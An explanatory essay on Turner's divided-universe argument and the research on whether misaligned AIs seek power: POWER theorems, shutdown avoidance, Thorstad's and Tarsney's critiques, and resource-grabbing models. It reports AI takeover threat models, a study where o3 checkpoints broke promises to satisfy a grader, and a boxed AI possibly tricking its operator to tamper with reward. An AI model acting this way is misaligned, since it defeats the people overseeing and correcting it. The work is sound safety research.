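# Alex Turner's "A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes": why a misaligned AI is dangerous

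## The divided universe and the claim it supports

The alignment problem is the problem of building an AI whose goals match what its makers want. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what they want, though the difference can be trivial. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions a system that values people drinking green tea only slightly too much. The worry is about very capable AIs whose goals differ greatly from what their makers want, and the usual argument that they are dangerous is about power. Whatever such an AI wants, it will probably do better if it has more of the resources that humans now hold and if humans can't switch it off.

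On 8 July 2021 Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, published a short post about a case where this account fails. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe split into two halves that cannot affect each other, with humanity in one and a misaligned AI in the other. The AI does not seek power over humanity because it cannot gain any. Turner concludes that misalignment alone is not enough to make an AI's pursuit of power dangerous to people, because the kind of world the AI acts in matters too.

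### Why a misaligned AI would seek power

Turner wrote for readers who already knew the argument that the post qualifies. The best-known version of that argument is the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals improve an agent's chances for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents will pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. In many situations, an AI that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to gather physical resources without limit and remove whatever might threaten it, even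 though it bears nobody ill will.

Turner had turned this idea into a claim about alignment in a 2020 post, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A policy is a rule for acting, and an optimal policy is one that achieves the goal at least as well as any other. Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. Power is the ability to achieve many different goals, and Turner's theorems make this notion precise.

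The conjecture follows from two sub-claims. The first is that as long as humans keep control over the future, their long-run ability to get what they want stays reasonably high, so no catastrophe has happened. The second is that, realistically, an AI has an incentive to take control from humans only to gain power for its own goal. If both hold, a catastrophe requires humans to lose control, and an AI would take that control to gain power.

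Turner was fairly sure of the claim about incentives. For the claim about control, Turner argued that much of what people care about adds up over time and space, so something terrible in one place does not stop people from making things better in another. By contrast, an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe could achieve nothing of value once anyone, anywhere, had tied one. A reader of the conjecture post doubted that human values add up quite so simply, since people regret events like the Holocaust so deeply that a large enough past horror might outweigh any later good.

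"Tend to" leaves room for exceptions, and Turner names some. A goal that an AI serves best by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal, one that values hurting people for its own sake, leads to catastrophe, but not because of power-seeking. An AI could also set off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Turner also limits the conjecture to agents in the real world, or in another sufficiently complex environment with several agents, so a perfect tic-tac-toe program is not a counterexample. The inactive and evil goals are exceptions because of what the AI wants, while the tic-tac-toe program is excluded because of its environment. In the 2021 post, Turner considers the role of the environment further, starting from a line in the conjecture post about competition for resources, "Not everyone can be king", and asking whether there are worlds where this is false.

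### The setup

Turner's drawing shows a person on Earth in the left half of the universe (the human half) and a robot on a planet in the right half (the AI half). The humans give the AI a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the universe, with higher numbers for histories the AI should prefer. The AI then acts to make that number as high as it can.

The humans specify the goal once. After that, the two halves evolve independently, and neither can affect or communicate with the other. The humans and the AI each have a utility function over the whole universe, and Turner assumes, for simplicity, that each function is the sum of one term for each half. Neither side learns how much utility the other half has contributed until the end of time, when it is too late to act on it.

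One reader of the 2021 post objected that an agent works out utility from its observations, and asked how anyone could get utility from a place they never observe. Turner answered that beliefs are enough. Someone who has beliefs about how the AI half begins, and knows how it will evolve, can assign probabilities to its possible histories and calculate the average utility. Turner would prefer to start a universe that fills with human flourishing over one that fills with suffering, even without ever seeing the result. The humans can never reach the AI after setting its goal. Turner says they set the goal by magic, and that the setup is not a proposal.

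### Why the human half drops out

Turner assumes that the AI uses something like causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In causal decision theory, those probabilities depend on what the act would cause and ignore what it would merely indicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, but it doesn't cause the next one to land heads.

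Now take the AI's utility function:

u(history) = u(human half) + u(AI half)

Both terms are the AI's own valuations. The first measures how much the AI likes what happens among the humans, which may have little to do with how well the humans fare. The expected utility of a policy is then the expected value of the first term plus the expected value of the second. No act of the AI changes the probability of anything in the human half, so the first expected value is the same number, c, under every policy. If policy A would bring the AI an expected a in its own half, and policy B an expected b, the comparison is

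(c + a) − (c + b) = a − b

and the human half has vanished from the decision.

This assumes only the boundary and the decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of causal decision theory, proposed by David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, in which the agent first lists the possible states of the parts of the world it cannot influence and gives each a probability that does not vary with its choice. In the divided universe, those parts include the entire history of the human half.

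Suppose the AI has three policies, worth 10, 40 and 90 to it in its own half, and expects 50 from the human half whichever policy it chooses. The last column shows the same choice when the AI finds the human half appalling.

| Policy | AI half | Human half | Total | Total if the human half is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 60 | −990 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 90 | −960 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 140 | −910 |

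Policy C beats B by 50 and A by 80 in both cases. The 50 could also represent the AI's uncertainty, such as an even chance of 0 or 100, without changing the ranking.

This works even if the AI is not indifferent to humans. It could have the evil goal from the conjecture post, which places enormous value on suffering in the human half. The first term might then be very large or very small, but no policy would affect it, so the AI would have no reason to try to change it.

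Additivity also matters less than it appears to in the algebra. It shortens the proof, but the boundary between the two halves would protect the humans without it. For example, if an AI wants the two halves to contain equal numbers of statues, its utility is not a sum of separate terms. It would have to guess how many statues the humans will build before deciding how many to build itself, but it still could not change the humans' number. The AI's decision theory matters more, since Turner allows that an AI with a different one might commit itself to threats against the humans.

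A reader of the 2020 post had already noticed that the "because" in its conjecture invites a stronger reading than Turner intended. People teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but it does not follow that they would tend to live if they had some. Similarly, an AI with no incentive to seek power over humans might harm them for another reason. The divided universe cannot rule this out for worlds like ours, because the boundary removes both the AI's motive for harming the human half and its means of doing so.

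### What stays hard

The humans still care about the AI half, and Turner lists three reasons why they may not like what they get there.

The first is Goodhart's law. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the work on it as the study of how optimizing a proxy can diverge from the intended goal. If humans give the AI an incomplete version of what they want, it will pursue that version. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad this can get. The model assumes that resources are limited, people draw utility from several features of the world, and the agent's objective covers only part of what they want. The paper derives the exact conditions under which endlessly optimizing any such objective drives overall utility arbitrarily low.

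Human value is also complex, so a complete objective is hard to write. A passage that Turner quotes in the conjecture post describes a hypothetical mind that has almost all of human value but lacks the dislike of boredom, so it replays a single optimized experience until the end of time.

Another problem is inner alignment. An AI trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps to improve its score, may not end up with the objective it was trained on, even if that objective is perfect. Training can produce a system that itself pursues an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explains that developers control the training objective but cannot directly specify the one the system acquires, and that the system only has to perform well on the training data.

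The boundary makes all this worse in one respect. Another reader of Turner's post pointed out that the humans must write their values in code, send the code across once, and have it work perfectly. Many promising approaches to alignment depend on people watching what an AI does and giving it feedback, which they can't do here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that outcomes can improve when people can update the proxy over time, which is also impossible in this setup. Turner replied to the reader that the post was not meant to recommend the divided universe as a good place to think about alignment.

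To extend the example, suppose the humans would value the AI half at 80 under policy A, 20 under B and nothing under C. The AI picks C regardless. The humans keep everything in their own half but miss out on the 80 an aligned AI could have given them. This is plainly a failure of alignment, even though the AI has taken nothing from anyone. Readers argued over whether it makes the stakes "lower".

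### Ofer's objection

Turner says that "Bostrom's original instrumental convergence thesis" needs to be applied carefully. A commenter, Ofer, asked what this meant. Ofer knew of only one such thesis, since the wording in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is almost identical to that of his 2012 paper. Ofer also didn't see how the example related to the thesis, because an AI alone in its half of the universe may still want to preserve itself, improve its own thinking, perfect its technology and acquire resources.

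The text of the paper supports Ofer's view. Bostrom rejects the idea that a superintelligence with no competitors would settle for a modest stock of resources. It could turn spare matter into faster computers, backups or defences, and once it can build probes that copy themselves, expanding into each further region of space takes very few resources. Even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it has made 32. The AI half would probably end up looking much like the aftermath of a takeover, with machinery spreading in every direction from one planet, except that nobody would have been in the AI's way.

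Turner agreed, and said the post was about a different step. Some arguments seemed to Turner to conclude that an AI will find a way to hurt us just from instrumental convergence, the AI being smart and humans existing. Turner thinks this inference is usually but not necessarily right, and the divided universe is an extreme case in which all the premises hold but the conclusion is false. Turner edited the post to make that clear.

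So the example does not refute Bostrom's thesis. Thorstad later distinguished three claims that help identify what it does refute. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. In the divided universe, the AI can make the first two claims true by taking every star on its side, but the third is still false because no amount of success there disempowers anyone here. Thorstad argues against the third claim by appealing to agents' motives. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. In Turner's example, the environment prevents the AI from disempowering humanity,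 however unscrupulous the AI is.

How often environments do so is a separate question, and Turner meant the word "usually" seriously. In September 2021, less than three months after the post, Turner said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021) that only a very small set of objective functions would lead an AI that maximizes over outcomes to select a non-catastrophic one, and that it is probably hard to land in that set.

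## What Turner's theorems prove about seeking power

Before writing the post, Turner had begun to state claims about power mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what an agent's best policy usually looks like if we know its environment but not its goal. The paper, whose final version came out in 2021, proves that in many environments, the best policy for most goals is to keep options open.

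The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that might come next. Those probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. A reward function, which stands for a goal, assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects the number for its current state at every step. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. The paper assumes finitely many states and an agent that can always see which one it is in.

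### Measuring POWER

Let V*(s) be the most discounted reward the agent can expect in total if it starts from state s and acts as well as possible. If V*(s) is high for many different reward functions, then s is a good place to be for many different goals. Turner and colleagues define POWER by averaging over those functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front rescales a total that would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

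The paper illustrates this with a small environment in which the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either will pick the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this agent's POWER is 2/3.

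In an intermediate case, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it must come straight back after each visit. If the second state gives more reward, the agent can collect that reward only on every other step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

These numbers depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the agent's only reward came from being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. So the definition alone doesn't imply that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

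### The orbit argument

Turner spent half a year, on and off, looking for a result that would hold whatever we believed about the agent's goal. The solution was to compare each reward function with its own rearrangements.

Turner illustrates this with an agent that can either take some candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. All three outcomes are final. The agent maximizes its average reward over an endless run, so all that matters is the reward for the outcome it ends up with. Suppose the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them:

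| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

These six reward functions form an orbit, the set of all functions we can get from one of them by swapping the rewards between states. Waiting is best in four of the six.

The same thing happens with any other numbers. Take a reward function that makes candy strictly the best outcome. Swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate makes chocolate best, and swapping the rewards for candy and the hug makes the hug best. Either way, the agent should now wait. The two swaps never produce the same function, because they make different outcomes best, and the same swap never turns two different functions into the same one. Each orbit therefore contains at least twice as many functions for which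 waiting is optimal as functions for which candy is strictly best, so waiting is optimal for at least two thirds of each orbit.

The general theorems in the 2021 paper apply when the futures available after one action contain a copy of the futures available after another, with some of the states relabelled. They then guarantee only that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is what the paper means by "most", so "most" can be as few as half of the reward functions that favour one of the two actions.

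The argument depends only on which states lead to which, not on what the agent wants, so the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment. The post about the divided universe has the same theme. Turner changes the environment's structure but leaves the AI's goals alone, and the AI no longer has a reason to seek power over humans.

"Most" here refers to the number of permutations, but an AI's designers don't pick a permutation at random. Turner proved that sticking to simple goals isn't enough to guarantee safety. If a short program specifies a goal that doesn't favour power, adding a few instructions to swap the states produces a program for a goal that does. But the proof's lower bound on the probability of power-seeking goals may be tiny.

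### Avoiding shutdown

The best-known application is to shutdown. It applies when the agent maximizes average reward, shutdown is a terminal state (one the agent can never leave), and there is some other state where the agent could remain for good. Under these conditions, for most reward functions, in the sense above, the optimal policy avoids shutdown if it can.

The theorem is about where agents end up, so it matters that an agent can't leave shutdown. A robot can pass through the middle of a room and end up elsewhere, but if it ends up anywhere other than shutdown, it must have avoided shutdown entirely. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the game but ignoring its score. Under most reward functions, it is still better not to walk straight into a ghost, because dying leaves Pac-Man with only one possible future.

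Even in this setting, the optimal policy doesn't always seek the most POWER. The paper's appendix describes an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorems also don't prove the claim that makes people worry about AI, which is that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, and they admit that they have no formal account of whether, when or why an agent that seeks POWER tends to take power from others.

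### POWER in the divided universe

The paper's definition of POWER is easy to apply to the divided universe, though Turner's post doesn't calculate anyone's POWER. Each state of the universe is a pair (h, a), where h is the state of the human half and a is the state of the AI half. The AI's actions influence which a comes next but don't influence h.

If the AI's reward depends only on a, then V* also depends only on a, and the AI half is a complete Markov decision process. The theorems apply to it unchanged. Where the AI half has the right structure, for most reward functions it will be optimal to keep options open there and avoid anything that would destroy the AI. If the AI also gets a separate reward for what happens in the human half, that reward adds the same constant to every option, as before.

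Human POWER over the human half has the same formula, except that V*(h) is now the best that humans can expect by their own actions. The formula doesn't include the AI's actions. Suppose the AI can go either to a dead end or to a place where it can choose between two lasting states, as in the small example. Its POWER would be 1/2 in the first and 2/3 in the second, but human POWER is the same whichever it picks.

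Humans also care about the AI half, so we might add a separate term to the human reward for its state, drawn at random so that every state there has the same expected reward. Human POWER still doesn't depend on the AI, because the extra term has the same average whatever the AI does. But the AI's choice can matter enormously for the goal that humans actually have. In the earlier example, they missed out on the 80 that an aligned AI could have given them. POWER doesn't reflect this loss because it measures control over a range of possible goals, and the humans had no control over the AI half left to lose once they had set the AI's goal.

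### From optimal policies to trained systems

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. The condition applies to procedures that take a setting, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training, and produce a decision. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if we can permute any setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

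If there are n ways of doing this, and they all lead to different settings, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. This proves the general form of the two-thirds argument, in which n is 2. It also covers procedures that don't maximize anything. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1. Even an agent that picks outcomes at random satisfies the condition, though a procedure that picks death at every setting does not.

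This makes the result broad, but a "tendency" in this sense has little to do with wanting power, since the random agent has no wants. To apply the theorem to a real training process, we would need to know whether changing the reward function redirects the trained system's behavior in the required way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because people can apply a useful general method to many different tasks.

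Turner later became more doubtful about what the theorems imply for real AI. In 2024, Turner added a note to the 2021 post that had explained the orbit argument to a wider audience. Turner still considered the technical explanations correct but no longer endorsed the post, because its speculation now seemed wrong. For example, the post had suggested that AIs would commonly pretend to share their makers' goals, which nobody had established. Turner also came to agree with a commenter that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided.

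The 2021 theorems also treat a reward function as a goal, but since 2022 Turner has argued that reward in training usually strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can has probably been thinking about trash, so training makes it more inclined to deal with trash, but doesn't necessarily make it care about the reward. If Turner is right, a fact about most reward functions doesn't directly apply to the goals of most trained systems.

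Recent evidence complicates this account. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its users and developers wanted or what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewarded. These are normally the same, so they trained copies of the model on invented documents in which the two conflicted. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed.

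They then gave the model a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The team also tested preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, while its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

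So reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader rewards. This is a problem for anyone who took Turner to mean that trained systems would ignore reward. Turner's position had already shifted by then, because language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. But Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that reliably puts the reward signal ahead of the task and tampers with it. The experiment doesn't settle whether that prediction is right. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose, and that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested.

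The divided universe avoids the whole question, since Turner simply stipulates an AI that maximizes the utility function humans give it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the 2021 theorems as mathematics but denies that they show AIs will seek enough power to disempower humanity. One of his objections is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and seeking POWER, and neither explains why an AI would try to disempower us. Avoiding shutdown matters if an AI is already trying, because it means we can't easily stop it. Seeking POWER only means getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wants to save the whales would also do.

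This is correct, and much of it is already in the paper's own admission about other agents. The divided universe and Thorstad's objection both show that something has to connect the AI's gain to our loss.

Thorstad also asks what happens if we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going in. Either we accept this and have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or we reply that a sensible agent would see the dream states as much the same. But if we reply that way, we can no longer rely on counting states, which the argument about shutdown also depends on.

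The example exposes a real weakness. An AI that wants paperclips would give the same reward to every way of counting sheep. The orbits include goals that reward each of these states differently, and few people would build an AI with such a goal. Turner had acknowledged a version of the problem in 2021, when he noted that designers often define rewards by features of a state and that a permuted reward function may be impossible to express in those terms.

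The AI's half of the divided universe is somewhat like a Dreamland that the AI never chose to enter, in that it is large and closed, with plenty to do inside. But Turner's argument about the divided universe doesn't count reward functions, so it doesn't depend on how we describe the states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can infer very little from permutations about what an actual agent will do. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean you were lucky not to turn out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations in which a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make you any more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of a capable AI that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

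How serious this is depends on which goals training produces, and the theorems don't address that. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But Thorstad's optimism about training also needs evidence, and o3's broken promises are slight evidence against it. The late version of the model often sided with the grader even when its reasoning acknowledged the conflict. Still, breaking a promise in a coding task is very far from disempowering humanity, and the model had received no safety training.

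The argument that the AI in the divided universe won't seek power over humans doesn't rely on the theorems, so these objections don't weaken it. But if Thorstad is right, we have less reason to think that a misaligned AI would seek power over us in our own world, where there is no boundary, and so less reason to think that the boundary removes a great danger.

### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that agents seek power by default, and tries to prove it with fewer assumptions. He replaces the Markov decision process with any finite tree of choices and chance events, in which agents maximize expected utility. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the final outcomes. He represents our ignorance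 of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

The results depend on how we define "a wider range". If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk to get there. These results make sense of the idea that most agents want to survive, since a living agent could usually get the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing.

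The result is weaker if one position offers a relabelled copy of the other's options plus something more, as in the orbit argument. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose that position as the other, but might not be more likely to.

Real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will prefer. For example, with three possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving an even chance of the other two. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest should choose the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that loves one outcome and cares nothing for the rest should choose the second,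 where its expected utility is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Unless we know which kind of agent we have, we can't predict its choice by ranking one position as more powerful.

Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would attract almost any agent unless it was already doing very well or would have to give up too much to get it. An AI that could overpower everyone else might have that chance, but one among many rivals of similar strength probably wouldn't. So the prediction again depends on the agent's surroundings, much as it does in Turner's post. In the divided universe, the AI could at most gain near-absolute power over its own half.

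Tarsney's proofs, like Turner's, are about what an agent gains for itself. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power will also have reason to take it from others.

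## When one agent's power comes at another's expense

An agent that seeks power has a reason to take it from others only if it gains more than it uses up in taking it. Suppose each half of the divided universe holds 100 units of resources, and the AI values only the resources it uses. While the boundary stands, each side keeps its own 100 units. Without the boundary, the AI could seize the human half. If doing so used up 10 units, the AI would end up with 190, a gain of 90, and humans would lose everything. If it used up more than 100 units, the AI would end up with less than it started with, so it would leave humans alone.

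The AI's goal is the same throughout, and it never cares about humans. What changes is how much it must spend to take resources from the humans' half, and the boundary effectively makes that amount infinite. The AI's existing wealth makes no difference, since even with a million units in its own half, it would still gain 90 by spending 10 to take 100.

### Taking from a region the AI doesn't care about

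In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a more general result. Their universe consists of several regions, and the agent's utility is a sum of one term for each region, as in Turner's post. What happens in a region depends only on its own state and the agent's actions there. But the agent has a single pool of resources, so it can take resources from one region and use them in another.

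They call an agent indifferent to a region if every state of that region is worth the same to it. Their main theorem then needs three conditions:

- Some series of actions in the region brings in new resources without using any up.
- The agent can carry out those actions with resources that its plans for the other regions leave free.
- The new resources make possible a plan for the other regions that is better than anything the agent could do there without them.

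If all three conditions hold, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A further theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. For example, if the region's best and worst states differ in value by 5 to the agent, it will still take resources from the region whenever they allow an improvement of more than 5 elsewhere.

Under the first condition, no single step may use up resources, so a raid that uses up 10 units before bringing in 100 doesn't strictly qualify. Benson-Tilsen and Soares evidently meant to include such cases, since their example is solar panels that eventually recover the energy used to make them.

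The region drops out of the AI's calculation here because the AI doesn't care about it, whereas the human half of the divided universe dropped out because the AI couldn't change it. The algebra is the same, but the AI in the divided universe leaves the humans alone, while this one takes their resources.

The theorem guarantees only one action that extracts something, which could be as minor as putting a solar panel in a desert. A bleaker conclusion comes from a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of m bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all but perhaps one of the bits in a region the agent is indifferent to. In a region it does care about,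 the agent sets nearly every bit to 1 or burns it.

In the Bit Universe, though, burning a bit uses no resources and nobody fights back. For the real world, Benson-Tilsen and Soares have to argue that an AI could take our resources without using many of its own. They point out that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. They also reject the reply that a powerful AI would find far more energy in space, since it could take both. We would be protected if stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded, as in the example with 100 units. They think this unlikely for a very powerful AI, and they expect it to trade with us only while it gains more from trade than from force. But their model has just one agent, so we can't use it to estimate how many more resources the AI would need to overcome human resistance.

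### Games with a fixed total

In a project Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players. Each player receives a goal at random and then chooses a strategy. A player's power is the reward it could expect, on average across its possible goals, if it responded as well as possible to the other players' actual strategies.

The main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Stavrianos proves that the players' combined power is never less than this total, and equals it exactly when they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

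A coin game shows why. Two players each show a coin, and the first gets a point if the coins match, while the second gets it if they don't. Suppose both always show heads. The first player could win every time by carrying on, and the second could win every time by switching to tails. Each has a power of 1, for a total of 2, though there is only one point to win. If both toss their coins instead, neither can expect more than half a point, and the total falls to 1. When one player makes a mistake, the other can exploit it and the player who made it can correct it, so the sum counts the same point twice. Among players who make no mistakes, one can have more power only if another has less.

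Stavrianos connects this with the Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture, since it suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. But this depends heavily on the assumption of a constant sum, which rules out trade that benefits everyone and wars that ruin everyone. Even the resource example doesn't satisfy that assumption, because the two sides have 200 units between them if the AI leaves humans alone and 190 if it doesn't. Stavrianos describes constant-sum games as a case of maximal misalignment, whereas a misaligned AI need only have different goals from ours. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow defines power as being able to pursue one's own ends effectively and without cost. He argues that if we don't know what an AI's ends are, we have no reason to think that its power and humanity's are zero-sum.

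### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied agents with unrelated goals by computing the POWER of two agents on a grid. One stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. Each agent gets a random reward between 0 and 1 for each pair of positions, and the two agents' rewards are independent.

The human learns first, finding the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human's policies, and the AI finds its best response to each. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns. Finally, the experimenters calculate each agent's POWER at every pair of positions and the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A negative correlation means that situations that are good for one agent tend to be bad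 for the other.

They began with a 3×3 grid, which has 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of positions, and found a correlation of about −0.5. They then moved to a maze with 31 cells. If the agents can share a cell, the maze has 961 pairs of positions. If they can't, it has 930, and each agent can block the other's way. They also varied how far ahead the agents look, using the discount rate γ:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
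|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, but blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents and worsened it between far-sighted ones. When agents can't share a cell, short-sighted agents standing next to each other get in each other's way and both lose POWER, so they share an interest in keeping apart. In one pair of positions, the AI stands in a corridor right beside the human, and in another it stands at a junction, where it has more options. When the agents could share a cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 in the first and 0.653 in the second. With blocking, it was lower in the first, at 0.640, than in the second, at 0.651.

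A far-sighted AI's POWER was highest exactly where it could trap the human in the maze's dead-end corridor by blocking the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised the experimenters. A less patient AI gained no visible advantage from standing near the exit.

In a summary of the work, Harris called the results direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis. That seems too strong. Some of the conflict may occur because the human can never adapt to the AI, and Harris and simonsdsuo say their own conclusions rest on anecdotal examples.

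The experiments without blocking are also less like the divided universe than they appear, because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. Neither agent can restrict where the other goes, but when the AI moves, the human's rewards change for every cell it could move to.

Turner's additive utilities rule this out, so in a divided world neither agent's POWER depends on the other's position. Suppose each agent has one position with a POWER of 1/2 and another with a POWER of 2/3. All four combinations occur equally often, so we can't predict one agent's POWER from the other's, and the correlation is zero. The same is true for any number of positions. The negative correlations therefore come from how the agents affect each other rather than from differences in their goals.

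### Influence and motive

This still leaves open which feature of the boundary keeps humans safe. Turner's post doesn't try to separate the AI's influence over humans from its reasons for harming them, but we can do so by comparing four cases:

| AI | Can it affect humans? | Can it gain by harming them? | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, no boundary, low price | Yes | Yes | They lose everything |
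| Indifferent, behind the boundary | No | No | No harm |
| Malicious, behind the boundary | No | No | No harm |
| Able to reach humans, with nothing to gain | Yes | No | No deliberate harm, but perhaps accidents |

Turner contrasts the first case with the second, but these differ in both influence and gain, so we can't tell from the contrast which one matters. The boundary works just as well against the malicious AI, which isn't competing for resources, and would also stop an AI that might otherwise poison our water by accident. So the divided universe shows that an AI must have some influence over people to harm them, but not that competition for resources is what makes a misaligned AI dangerous. To test that, we would have to remove only the AI's gain and keep its influence, as in the fourth case.

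*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design for an AI of roughly this kind. The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It works in episodes and tries to maximize only its reward for the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn no reward. The operator can then leave and act on what the AI wrote, which might change the world enormously. But the AI can't use any power it gains outside the room to increase its reward, because the episode is already over.

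But the AI has to believe this, and it learns about the world from experience. As long as nobody has tampered with the computer, the AI's experience fits the belief that its reward is whatever the operator gives just as well as the belief that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. An AI with the second belief might trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

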